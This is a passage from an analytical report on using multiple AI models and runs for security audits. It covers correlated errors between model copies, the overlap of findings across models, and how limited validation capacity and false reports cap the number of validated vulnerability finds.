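| Limit of the harness or input | Missed | Missed | Often found |

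The new run matters because some flaws turn up in only a few runs. If a second model finds five flaws that the first one missed, another run of the first model might have found three of them, so the two models need equal numbers of runs. Finding a flaw may also require both a better model and a file that the old harness left out, so that neither change is enough alone. Testing both models in both harnesses would reveal this.

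"Hard for anyone" is the least certain diagnosis, since it only means that nothing tried so far has worked. Switching between language models can't settle it, because the models are trained on much of the same text and may share an error that a human expert or a conventional testing tool wouldn't make.

In one of the cleaner comparisons of how a model's weights affect correlation, Begin and colleagues tested Tulu 3 before and after a stage of training that teaches it to prefer certain answers over others. On the same kind of questions, the correlation between copies of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy rose only from 64% to 67%. The questions hadn't become harder, so the extra correlation must have come from the training.

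Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems to measure how much more often two AI-written programs failed the same tests than chance would predict, given how many tests each failed. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests, where zero would mean independence. It was 0.36 lower for programs from different models than for programs from the same model, but changing the prompt style made a difference of only 0.03. Part of the dependence therefore comes from sharing the same weights, and hardly any comes from the wording of the prompt.

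Most of it remained after a change of model, but that result is harder to interpret because the score's baseline treats all the tests in a group as equally difficult. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even programs from unrelated authors would score above zero if some tests were harder than others. The remainder could come from differences in test difficulty, a gap that all twelve models share, or both.

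In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

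The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages, so it wasn't a blind spot of one model. The models were capable of avoiding it, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Each combination produced only one program, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that made the mistake would make it again.

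Some of the other failures involved angles. Ron and colleagues attribute them to the specification, which leaves open which of two ways of measuring an angle to use. The two agree in exact arithmetic but not in the programs' limited-precision comparisons. The students who compared cosines in 1986 had much the same problem, but Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. To test whether the specification is the cause, one could rewrite the passage about angles, run the same agents several times with each wording, and count how often the failures return.

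## How much do copies of one model, and different models, overlap in practice?

Overlap is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, because researchers can compare the agents' mistakes directly. An audit has no complete answer key, and the overlap also depends on how people merge and confirm the reports.

### Copies that answer the same questions

Begin and colleagues ran their simulated market with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents to see whether more copies would do better. Each agent was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. One agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

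| Agents in the market | Accuracy | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.67 | 1.48 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so 35 extra copies made no measurable difference.

These agents had some contact, since each could see the market price, which reflects earlier bets. Begin and colleagues therefore also ran four small models from different developers outside the market, with no contact between runs. Errors from two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For two different models, the correlation was 0.40.

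To translate this into the terms of a search, let m be the share of questions that each agent gets wrong and ρ the correlation. Then

chance that a second agent is right where the first was wrong = (1 − m)(1 − ρ).

If each agent gets 30% wrong, a second copy corrects about 22% of the first one's mistakes, a different model corrects 42%, and an independent agent would correct 70%. A different model is therefore about twice as useful as a copy here, but much less useful than an independent agent would be. The formula covers only the second agent.

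The correlation also depends on temperature. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had dropped to 62%, so some of the added variety came from additional mistakes.

The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which different models may have learned from the same texts. Begin and colleagues accept that this may inflate their correlations. But their models were small. They cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 350 language models in which correlated errors were widespread and increased with capability. If that holds for the models people now use in audits, 0.40 may be too low for them.

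### Votes, debates and identical choices

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of identical agents with mixed groups on seven sets of tasks. In some groups the agents voted without communicating, and in others they debated. As more identical agents voted, results improved at first and then levelled off. The main result is that two varied agents can match or beat 16 identical ones.

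The benefit of variety depends on what varies. In one comparison, all the agents came from the same pool of three models, and only their personas (the characters their prompts told them to adopt) differed. Different personas usually improved the scores of equal-sized groups by a few percentage points. But two voters with different personas scored lower than 16 with the same persona, with 87.3% against 89.7% on school mathematics problems and 81.8% against 84.9% on science questions.

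Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the effective number of different answers a group gives as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits, so four equally common answers count as four. On hard mathematics problems, 30 agents that debated gave about 1.8 effective answers, while another 30 that only reconsidered their own answers gave about six.

However, the extra answers were mostly different wrong ones. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each agent was right or wrong, the effective number of agents hit a ceiling with or without debate. Only mixing different models raised that ceiling. An audit can likewise produce a growing variety of reports but hardly any more real flaws.

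Neither of these studies measured a search, where a lone correct report doesn't have to win a majority. Voting results can therefore understate how much an extra searcher helps, especially one that is usually wrong but sometimes finds what the others miss.

Copies can also make the same choices before they have found anything. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of the 30 agents picked the same branch name, so two agents drawn at random had at least a 35% chance of matching. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. The agents could have talked to each other and divided up the ideas, but more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

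These experiments look at the branch names that copies choose and don't measure how many flaws copies share. But if agents are as likely to choose the same files as the same names, many of them will start in the same place. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and instructions.

### Twenty-four configurations on one codebase

Galea Curmi and Wilde made the most detailed comparison of models in an actual audit. Their target was a gateway that passes requests to language-model providers, and its flaws were not public when they scanned it. The harness used text patterns to select about 150 source files and gave them to every configuration to investigate. Each of the 24 configurations paired a different model with an agent program, and each ran twice.

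After the models had reviewed their own findings, Galea Curmi and Wilde split up reports that described several problems and merged those with the same root cause. A model from a different family then checked each new finding against the source code. A new flaw counted only if a test could also reproduce it on a local copy of the program.

The 48 runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration, with the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs, and the weakest found 17. Of the 265 flaws, 38 (14.3%) appeared in only one model's results. Among ordinary bugs, which Galea Curmi and Wilde counted separately, 35% appeared in only one model's results.

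Across the two-run lists, each security flaw turned up in about eight of the 24 configurations on average. If all 265 flaws had been equally easy to find and the configurations independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected to turn up in only one configuration. In fact, 38 did, which implies that some flaws were much harder to find than others, at least for most of these models.

If each of the 24 configurations counts as one run, the Good–Turing estimate is that a 25th would add 38/24, or about 1.6, new security flaws. Someone who had used only GLM-5.3 could gain much more, since the other 23 configurations found 105 flaws that it missed. The number of new flaws another model adds therefore depends heavily on how many models an auditor has already used.

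Even 48 runs didn't find everything. Experiments with other prompts and background information, and a second look at reports the models had rejected, turned up 65 more confirmed flaws and bugs.

Two runs of the same configuration typically shared about half of the flaws on their combined list. This overlap was between 0.41 and 0.62 for 22 of the 24 configurations. The lowest and highest overlaps, 0.35 and 0.83, came from models that found very few flaws. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found 13 flaws in one run and 10 in the other, with six in common. Gemma-4-31B found 19 and 23, with 19 in common.

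"Overlap" can also mean the share of one list that appears on another, which gives a higher figure. GLM-5.3's two runs found 127 and 115 flaws, with 82 in common. Those 82 are 51% of the combined list but 65% of the first run's. The difference is largest when one list is much longer. In Anthropic's swarm experiment, a coordinated group and a set of separate agents had 12 finds in common, which is 4% of their combined list but 57% of the separate agents' finds.

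Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures describe combinations of model and agent program, not models alone. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's agent software, and most of the open models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program. Some models may have found flaws that no other model did partly because of their tools. The figures also all come from a single codebase.

### Three models that shared one finding

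By contrast, a test by the security company Echo found little overlap between models. According to its press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct issues, 100 (83%) were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. Echo sells a product that runs several models to look for vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in finding little overlap.

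*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the 121 issues remained after Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behavior and issues that an attacker could not reach from 446 original findings. All three models had originally reported eight of the same issues, but Echo removed seven of those, so agreement between models did not guarantee that an issue was real or worth reporting.

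In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), each model ran only once on each project. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both missed a flaw that Mythos found, but for different reasons. Echo's researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol examined it but was looking for a different kind of attack. Another run of GLM-5.3 might have opened the right file, but GPT-5.6 Sol might have needed a different question.

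The small overlap looks like evidence that the models have very different abilities, but three equally good, independent searchers would produce almost the same counts. Suppose the projects contained 288 flaws, and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding each of them:

| Found by | Echo's count | Three independent, equally good searchers |
|---|---|---|
| One model only | 100 | 100 |
| Two models | 20 | 20 |
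| All three | 1 | 1.3 |

The values 288 and one in six were chosen to match the first two rows, so only the last row is a test, and it is a weak one. The Chao2 formula also gives 288 for these counts. Still, the table shows that Echo's result doesn't require models with special strengths. Three copies of one model could also have produced it if each run found a different sixth of the flaws.

### How the counting changes the result

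The share of flaws that only one model finds depends heavily on the number of models. If 24 models had each searched Echo's projects twice, with the same one-in-six chance of finding each flaw on every run, that share would have been about 0.2% instead of 83%. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 14.3% therefore suggests much greater differences between models than a direct comparison with Echo's 83% would imply.

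The number of runs also matters, because with only one run per model, researchers can easily mistake variation between runs for a difference between models.

Merging can also change the result. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching the hardest part of scaling up their study, because models describe the same cause in different words, place it on different lines, or combine several causes in one report. If ten of Echo's 100 single-model issues were really five issues, each described differently by two models, the single-model share would fall only from 83% to 78%, but the Chao2 estimate of the total would fall from 288 to 224. Merging too much, by contrast, makes searchers look more alike than they are.

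Galea Curmi and Wilde required a working test for every new flaw. Echo ran such tests only on the 55 issues that the models had rated High or Critical, and Smith reports that 13 of the 55 did not work at all. GLM-5.3, one of the three competitors, wrote the tests. If the same proportion of all 121 issues were false, and only one model had reported each false one, 71 of the remaining 92 issues, or 77%, would still have been found by only one model. False reports at that rate would explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies.

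Who chooses where to look probably matters more. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, every model received the same files, whereas GLM-5.3 could leave a relevant part of Echo's projects unopened. Models agree far more when someone shows them exactly where to look. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a known flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and all eight found the flaw.

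Wu and colleagues' scans of Pillow, where every model judged the same list of suspicious places, show a similar pattern. One run of gpt-5-mini covered 78% of what GPT-5.6 Sol reported and 72% of what GPT-5.6 Luna reported. It covered only slightly more of what another gpt-5-mini run reported. However, all these models come from OpenAI and may be unusually similar.

### Three explanations for a small overlap

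Even with careful counting, two models can have short lists in common for quite different reasons. Suppose models A and B each report 20 flaws, four of which are the same, so the combined list has 36. Three simplified cases fit these numbers:

- **Complementary skill.** A finds the same 20 real flaws in every run, and B finds its own 20 in every run.
- **Too few runs.** The target has 100 flaws, and every run of either model has a 20% chance of finding each one.
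- **False reports.** The target has only four flaws, which both models always find. Each run also makes up 16 others.

| Explanation | Shared by A and B | Shared by two runs of A | Real flaws among the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary skill | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| Too few runs | 4 | about 4 | 36 |
| False reports | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The overlap between A and B doesn't distinguish these cases, so an auditor needs to run A again and validate the reports. If the models have complementary skills, B adds 16 flaws that no number of runs of A would find. If there were too few runs, a second run of A is as good as a run of B. If the reports are false, both runs only create more work for the validator.

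Real audits mix all three. Galea Curmi and Wilde's validation removed most false reports, yet their identical runs still shared only about half of their finds, so chance accounts for much of the variation. Echo's single runs don't allow this comparison. In the Snyk benchmark by Tal, Kloos and colleagues, only 22 of the 161 reports outside the reference list appeared in all five runs. This low overlap is consistent with false reports, but also with real flaws that are hard to find.

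Repeated attempts at a known flaw are a better test of skill. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, compared models in *Needles and haystacks*. The open model Qwen 3.6 matched the best models on one flaw in six of eight attempts. DeepSeek failed in all eight, though three of those produced an empty response. Even excluding the empty responses, two equally capable models would show a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

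That difference could just mean that Qwen is the better model. Semgrep's stronger evidence for complementary skill is that, when Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 had to examine whole files, each did well where the other failed. However, the tests covered only a few flaws, so they give little indication of how often this happens across a codebase.

### What five configurations missed in wolfSSL

Wu and colleagues used later disclosures to count missed vulnerabilities in an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, as they had with Pillow. In the old code, they could locate 64 of the vulnerabilities listed in the notes for the next three releases. They compared five configurations, including two that used their own harness.

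| Configuration | Vulnerabilities found, of 64 |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' harness, gpt-5-mini | 33 |
| Wu and colleagues' harness, gpt-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 combined | 35 |
| OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's harness, Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
| All five configurations combined | 43 |

Kimi-K2.5 received the same 6,099 suspicious places as gpt-5-mini and added only two vulnerabilities. The three other harnesses, which ran other models, added eight more. Anthropic's and Visa's harnesses used the same model, but Anthropic's found 15 vulnerabilities and Visa's found 3. In this test, the harness had a large effect on what a model found, and a second model in the same harness added little.

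None of the five found the other 21. If the three outside harnesses had missed vulnerabilities independently of one another and of Wu and colleagues' pair, all five would have missed about 14. Part of the excess arises because four of the 21 are in files that none of the harnesses could parse (hand-written assembly code and a header file). Without those four, the expected number is about 11 and the actual number is 17, so the unreadable files don't explain all of the excess.

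In at least one of the remaining misses, the code reused a number that should have been different for each encrypted message. The mistake appears only when one compares successive messages, so no single line looks dangerous. Wu and colleagues' harness had no rule for this mistake, and they do not explain why the other harnesses missed it.

The ranking of the harnesses is less reliable than the list of shared misses. Wu and colleagues built the winning harness, which filed 103 and 70 reports with its two models, compared with 52 from OpenAI's harness and no more than 26 from each of the others. Wu's team counted a report as a hit if it named the right file and function, even if it described a different mistake there. This rule agreed with 59 of 63 earlier decisions made by hand. Two of the four errors credited a competitor with a vulnerability it had not identified.

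### The same flaw from several reporters

Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to maintainers. The duplicates arrived during the embargo, the period when maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

Bagnall (2026) writes in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the developers of Samba, a file-sharing program, receive perhaps a third of their valid security bugs more than once. He adds that the invalid reports have so far all been "invalid in their own ways". If that pattern is general, false reports make searchers look less alike than they are, and the overlap rises once a validator removes those reports. Two counterexamples are Echo's seven rejected reports that all three models shared and the false database vulnerability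 that all 25 model runs reported in the Snyk benchmark.

Bagnall's figure of one third is a rough impression, not a measured rate. It also leaves out every group that would have found the flaw after the fix came out. He doesn't say which models the reporters used, so the duplicates could come from copies of one model, from different models that find the same easy flaws, or from people who used no AI.

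Similar coincidences happen outside software auditing. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a graduate student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California who worked separately on the same problem in quantum cryptography. The student and the cryptographers both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways, and submitted their papers three hours apart.

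Duplicates can be frequent even when two searches overlap as little as they did in Echo's test. If each search has a one-in-six chance of finding a flaw, two independent searches will both find it only one time in 36. But if 20 independent groups each search the same program once, the chance that at least two of them find that flaw is 87%. A company that scans its code with one model may well miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another, while the maintainers of a popular program receive several reports of the same flaw.

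## Why can coverage rise while validated finds do not?

A report becomes a validated find only if someone checks it, the flaw is real, and the validator manages to confirm it. The number of validated finds is therefore a product:

validated finds = distinct reports × share checked × share of those that are real × share of the real ones that the validator confirms.

Extra searchers produce more reports, but they can lower the share that gets checked and the share that is true. A validator with a fixed amount of time checks a smaller share of a longer list, and once the easy flaws have run out, most new reports may be false. The validator may also be unable to confirm some kinds of flaw, however many reports it receives. An audit that needs only one validated find gains almost nothing from extra searchers once that find is nearly certain.

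### A longer list and the same twenty checks

Suppose each run on the ten-flaw target also produces five false reports, drawn with equal probability from a pool of 200. Each false report then has a 2.5% chance of appearing in any one run, so k runs collect about 200 × (1 − 0.975^k) distinct false reports. Suppose also that the validator makes no mistakes but has time to check only 20 reports, which it picks at random.

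| Runs | Distinct reports | Real flaws among them | Share real | Validated finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 32% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.4 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 29 | 5.3 | 18% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 51 | 6.2 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 87 | 7.2 | 8% | 1.7 |

Three runs are the best choice here because they produce a list about as long as the validator can handle. More runs put more real flaws on the list, but the validator confirms fewer of them. Twenty runs produce fewer validated finds than one.

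This decline requires both false reports and a limit on checking. With unlimited checking, validated finds would rise from 5.3 after five runs to 7.2 after twenty. Without false reports, the list could never exceed ten entries, so 20 checks would cover it. Extra runs would also do no harm if they kept repeating the same ten false reports, because the list could then never exceed 20 entries.

Once the list is longer than 20, the expected number of validated finds is 20 times the share of reports that are real. Another run then helps only if that share is higher among its new reports than on the existing list. In this example, the sixth run adds 0.27 real flaws and 4.4 false reports on average. About 6% of its new reports are real, compared with 18% of those already on the list.

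A group that must hand in a single answer has a similar problem. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, model the expected quality of that answer as

s × (quality of the group's best answer) + (1 − s) × (quality of its average answer),

where s measures how well someone selects from the answers. It is 0 for a random pick and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the best model scores 70 alone, while a mixed group averages 60 and its best answer scores 80. The mixed group is better only if s is above 0.5. With random picks, every member who is weaker than the average lowers the expected result, so the best group is the best model on its own.

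Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks. A mixed group's win rate against a single model was 81% when a panel of judge models picked the answer, but about 50% with a majority vote. The 81% is probably too high, because the effects shrank by more than half when judges not involved in the selection did the scoring, though their direction stayed the same.

### Ranking reports by agreement

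If real flaws tend to turn up in many runs and false reports in only one, the validator can start with the reports that appear in most runs instead of picking at random.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* gives this idea some support, since 85% of the findings that matched the reference list recurred in all five scans, compared with 14% of the unmatched reports. But the five Claude configurations differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort made 60 distinct unmatched reports, 37 of them only once. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort made five, all of which recurred, so counting repeats would have removed none of them.

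The reference list came from Snyk's code scanner, so an unmatched report isn't necessarily false. In one program, all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability that the scanner missed and that Snyk's researchers think is probably real. The runs were also unanimous in the false report about the mock database function, so agreement couldn't distinguish the likely vulnerability from the false one.

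The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast between 85% and 14%. A report counted as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. Two unmatched reports counted as the same only if they gave the same type, file and line. If a model repeated an unmatched report but placed it one line away, the scoring would count two different reports, neither of which recurred.

Ranking works best when false reports are rare and unrelated, as they are in the ten-flaw example. The validator still has 20 checks, but it now starts with the reports that the most runs made and breaks ties at random.

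| Runs | Validated finds, random checks | Validated finds, ranked checks | Hard flaws on the list | Hard flaws validated, random checks | Hard flaws validated, ranked checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Ranking more than doubles the validated finds after ten runs and makes extra runs useful again, but nearly all of the benefit is in easy and medium flaws. After twenty runs, the list contains almost four times as many hard flaws as after five, but ranked checking confirms fewer than half as many as it did after five. A hard flaw with a 1% detection probability almost never turns up twice in 20 runs. If it turns up once, it is ranked among about 62 false singletons, and the validator usually runs out of checks before reaching it.

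Ranking by agreement defeats the purpose of running twenty copies if the goal was to find rare flaws. Random checks would confirm about three times as many hard flaws after 20 runs, but would miss most of the easy ones. The best order for checking depends on how much a rare flaw matters compared with a common one, and on whether another search would find the common ones anyway.

### Three workers on twenty small programs

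In David and Gervais's experiment, each searcher had its own checking capacity. The 600 runs tested five ways of organizing agents with three models on 20 target programs, each with and without access to the source code. Every run had the same prompts, tools and budget. A conventional program, not a language model, checked whether a run had named the right type of vulnerability and demonstrated its effect.

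| Organization | Claims tested in each run | Right type named | Validated | Cost per validated find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its whole list, until one succeeds | 59.2% | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three independent workers | The whole list of each worker | 74.2% | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | The top claim in the vote, then the runner-up | 53.3% | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Planner with specialists | The planner's top claim | 43.3% | 36.7% | $0.115 |
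| Two branches | One claim from each branch | 60.0% | 51.7% | $0.155 |

In this experiment as a whole, detection and validated finds were both higher with three independent workers than with a single agent. The validator confirmed the same share of correct claims, 86%, in both cases.

The three agents that voted did worse than one agent alone. They also searched separately, but each could vote only for its top claim, and the group could test only two claims. A correct claim that came second on one agent's list could not be tested. The planner, which tested a single claim, did worst. The organizations differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking capacity, but it is consistent with the example with 20 checks.

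Over 120 runs each, the single agent produced 61 validated finds for about $3.50 in total, and the three workers produced 77 for about $11. The average validated find therefore cost about 2.5 times as much with three workers as with one. The 16 additional finds cost about $0.47 each, eight times the single agent's average.

### When one find is already nearly certain

The results for each program explain most of the gap between the three workers' 64.2% and the 88% that the independence formula predicts. In 11 of the 40 cases (each program with and without source access), no run produced a validated find, and in another 11 all 15 runs did. Extra workers could make no difference in either group. In the other 18 cases, the single agent succeeded in 28 of 54 runs (52%) and the three workers in 44 (81%). For a success rate of 52%, the independence formula predicts 89%, which is much closer to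 the observed 81%.

In the 11 cases that always succeeded, a single worker's chance of a find was already about 1. The second and third workers raised the cost but produced no additional validated finds, because each case had only one target vulnerability.

The same thing can happen in a target with many flaws if the audit needs to find only one. In the ten-flaw example, if each run finds or misses each flaw independently, one run finds at least one flaw about 96% of the time, and two runs do so 99.8% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether the program is unsafe to release could stop there, although two runs find only 3.6 of the ten flaws on average. Anyone who looked only at the success rate could miss that most of the flaws are still in the program.

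Access to the source code moves many cases toward this ceiling. With the source, David and Gervais's three workers had a validated rate of 75.0% and the single agent had 68.3%, a difference that could be chance. Without it, the rates were 53.3% and 33.3%, a much clearer gain. The small size of the programs probably contributes too, since each has only 15 to 44 lines and a single agent with the source can easily read everything. In a large codebase, far fewer flaws would be nearly certain to turn up in one run.

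### Forty-nine correct diagnoses and no proof

On four of the 20 programs, agents with source access named the right type of vulnerability in 49 of 60 runs but did not produce a validated find in any of them. The four are small C programs, and their vulnerabilities are two memory errors, a predictable security token and a timing flaw.

| Program's vulnerability | Right type named, of 15 runs | Validated |
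|---|---|---|
| Memory error: writing past a buffer | 15 | 0 |
| Predictable security token | 8 | 0 |
| Timing flaw in a file check | 11 | 0 |
| Memory error: using freed memory | 15 | 0 |

On these programs, the single agent named the right type in 10 of 12 runs (83%), and the three independent workers did so in all 12. Neither setup produced a validated find. Because detection had already reached 100% with three workers, even thirty could not have raised it, and nothing suggests they would have produced the missing proof.

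On the other 16 programs, all 201 runs that named the right type of vulnerability with source access also validated it. Each program's correct diagnoses thus either all passed validation or all failed it. This suggests a fixed obstacle on the four programs where all failed, because if the agents' skill at proving a flaw varied from run to run, at least some programs would probably have mixed results.

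David and Gervais do not settle whether the agents or the validator caused the failures. They write that the agents named the right kind of flaw but had difficulty completing a demonstration, which would mean the agents were at fault. The validator accepted all 15 runs on each of two other C programs, so it could confirm some flaws in that language. But a timing flaw may appear only occasionally, and a predictable token need not cause a crash, so a validator that relies on an obvious signal might miss a correct demonstration. An expert could write a demonstration known to work for each program and check whether the validator accepts it.

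### When the validator accepts wrong answers

A validator can also accept wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests let some wrong programs through, more attempts give both correct and wrong programs more chances to pass. This limits the accuracy of the programs that pass, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

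Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single problem:

1. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct. The validator accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f.
2. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability pt. It is accepted, correct or not, with probability a = pt + (1 − p)f.
3. After N attempts, the chance that the validator has accepted at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^N.
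4. If the group then hands in one of the accepted attempts at random, that attempt is correct with probability pt/a.

Multiplying the last two gives

chance of handing in a correct answer = (pt/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

Only the second factor grows with N, so the first factor limits the chance of success. With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that limit is 67%, and ten attempts give a 51% chance of success. But the chance that at least one attempt is correct passes 99.9% well before 100 attempts.

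Stroebl and colleagues had models write short programs for two standard benchmarks. They used the original tests as the validator and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones.

This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that, on one of the benchmarks, the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes far fewer. Suppose the weak model is right 2% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that all correct programs pass. Then 42% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

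Wrong programs that pass can also make extra attempts harmful. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that passed. Even when making an attempt lost no points, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that still lack a passing program after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, so the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

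An audit produces a list instead of a single answer, so a false confirmation needn't displace a real find, but false confirmations accumulate. Suppose the validator in the ten-flaw example checks every report, confirms all the real ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones. After five runs, it has accepted 5.3 real flaws and 1.2 false reports. After 100 runs, the totals are 8.9 and 9.2. The confirmed list has almost tripled in length, but the number of real flaws on it has risen by only about two thirds.

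Checking each report several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges give, even when it is wrong. On a set of science questions, where fewer judges accepted the wrong answers, taking the majority of nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

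A strict validator can also reject correct results. Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt by software-repair agents through a language-model validator lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. When the validator rejected a correct repair, there was no second attempt to use instead.

### When the validator is a copy of the searcher

Many harnesses give a report to a fresh session of the model that wrote it. The fresh session starts without the earlier reasoning but has the same weights, so it may misread the code in the same way.

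Galea Curmi and Wilde examined the reports that such a review rejects. In their comparison of 24 configurations, each model reviewed its own reports in a separate session, and only the reports it kept went on to an independent review. The researchers later reviewed the rejected reports too. Of 1,232 reports that a model had explicitly rejected, they judged 680 to be true, 541 to be false and 11 to be uncertain. By this standard, more than half of the rejections were mistakes, though the later review may also contain errors.

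The loss of actual flaws was smaller than that, because models often rejected one report of a flaw while keeping another report of the same flaw. After duplicates were merged, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and bugs and lost 455, or about 10% of the total. Both figures count a flaw once for each model that found it. The review also removed 541 false reports that someone would otherwise have had to check.

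The models also let false reports through. After the self-review, the share of security reports that later stages could not confirm ranged from 5.5% for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for Minimax-M3. It is unclear how much of this comes from shared weights, because Galea Curmi and Wilde did not have a second model review the same raw reports under the same conditions. A second review by the same model might also have reversed some of the verdicts.

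Extra copies can make up for such mistakes if the reviewer does not repeat them every time. Suppose a model reports some flaw in half of its runs, and its reviewer wrongly rejects half of those reports, independently each time. Each run then yields a validated find with probability 0.25, and ten runs yield at least one 94% of the time. If the reviewer always rejects that flaw, the probability is zero for any number of runs. To anyone who reads only the final list, the model then seems unable to find the flaw, even though it reports it in half of its runs.

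### Reports that nobody has checked yet

In deployed systems, searching often runs in parallel while checking does not. Wu and colleagues send small batches of code to many model sessions at once, but their last stage tests one report at a time so the tests don't interfere with each other, and restores the test environment after each report. More searchers therefore add to the queue without speeding up this stage.

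Of Wu and colleagues' 2,933 reports, 808 never reached the last stage, including 704 from FreeBSD. They call these a backlog rather than a negative result. The last stage had tested 1,485 other FreeBSD reports and obtained runtime evidence for 459 (31%). If the 704 waiting FreeBSD reports are similar, they contain about 218 more finds that the project could confirm without more searching.

The share of tested reports with runtime evidence varied greatly between programs:

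| Program | Reports tested | With runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| wxo-clients, a business software kit | 46 | 41 (89%) |
| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | 195 | 95 (49%) |
| FreeBSD | 1,485 | 459 (31%) |
| ImageMagick, an image tool | 162 | 4 (2%) |
| guava, a Java library | 22 | 0 |

At these rates, ten new reports on wxo-clients would yield about nine finds with runtime evidence, while it would take about 40 tests on ImageMagick to get one. Reports that produced no such evidence weren't necessarily false, because some flaws are hard to trigger in a test environment. The overall total of 644 finds also depends on the standard of proof. Only 62 met the study's strictest standard, which requires a working demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw.

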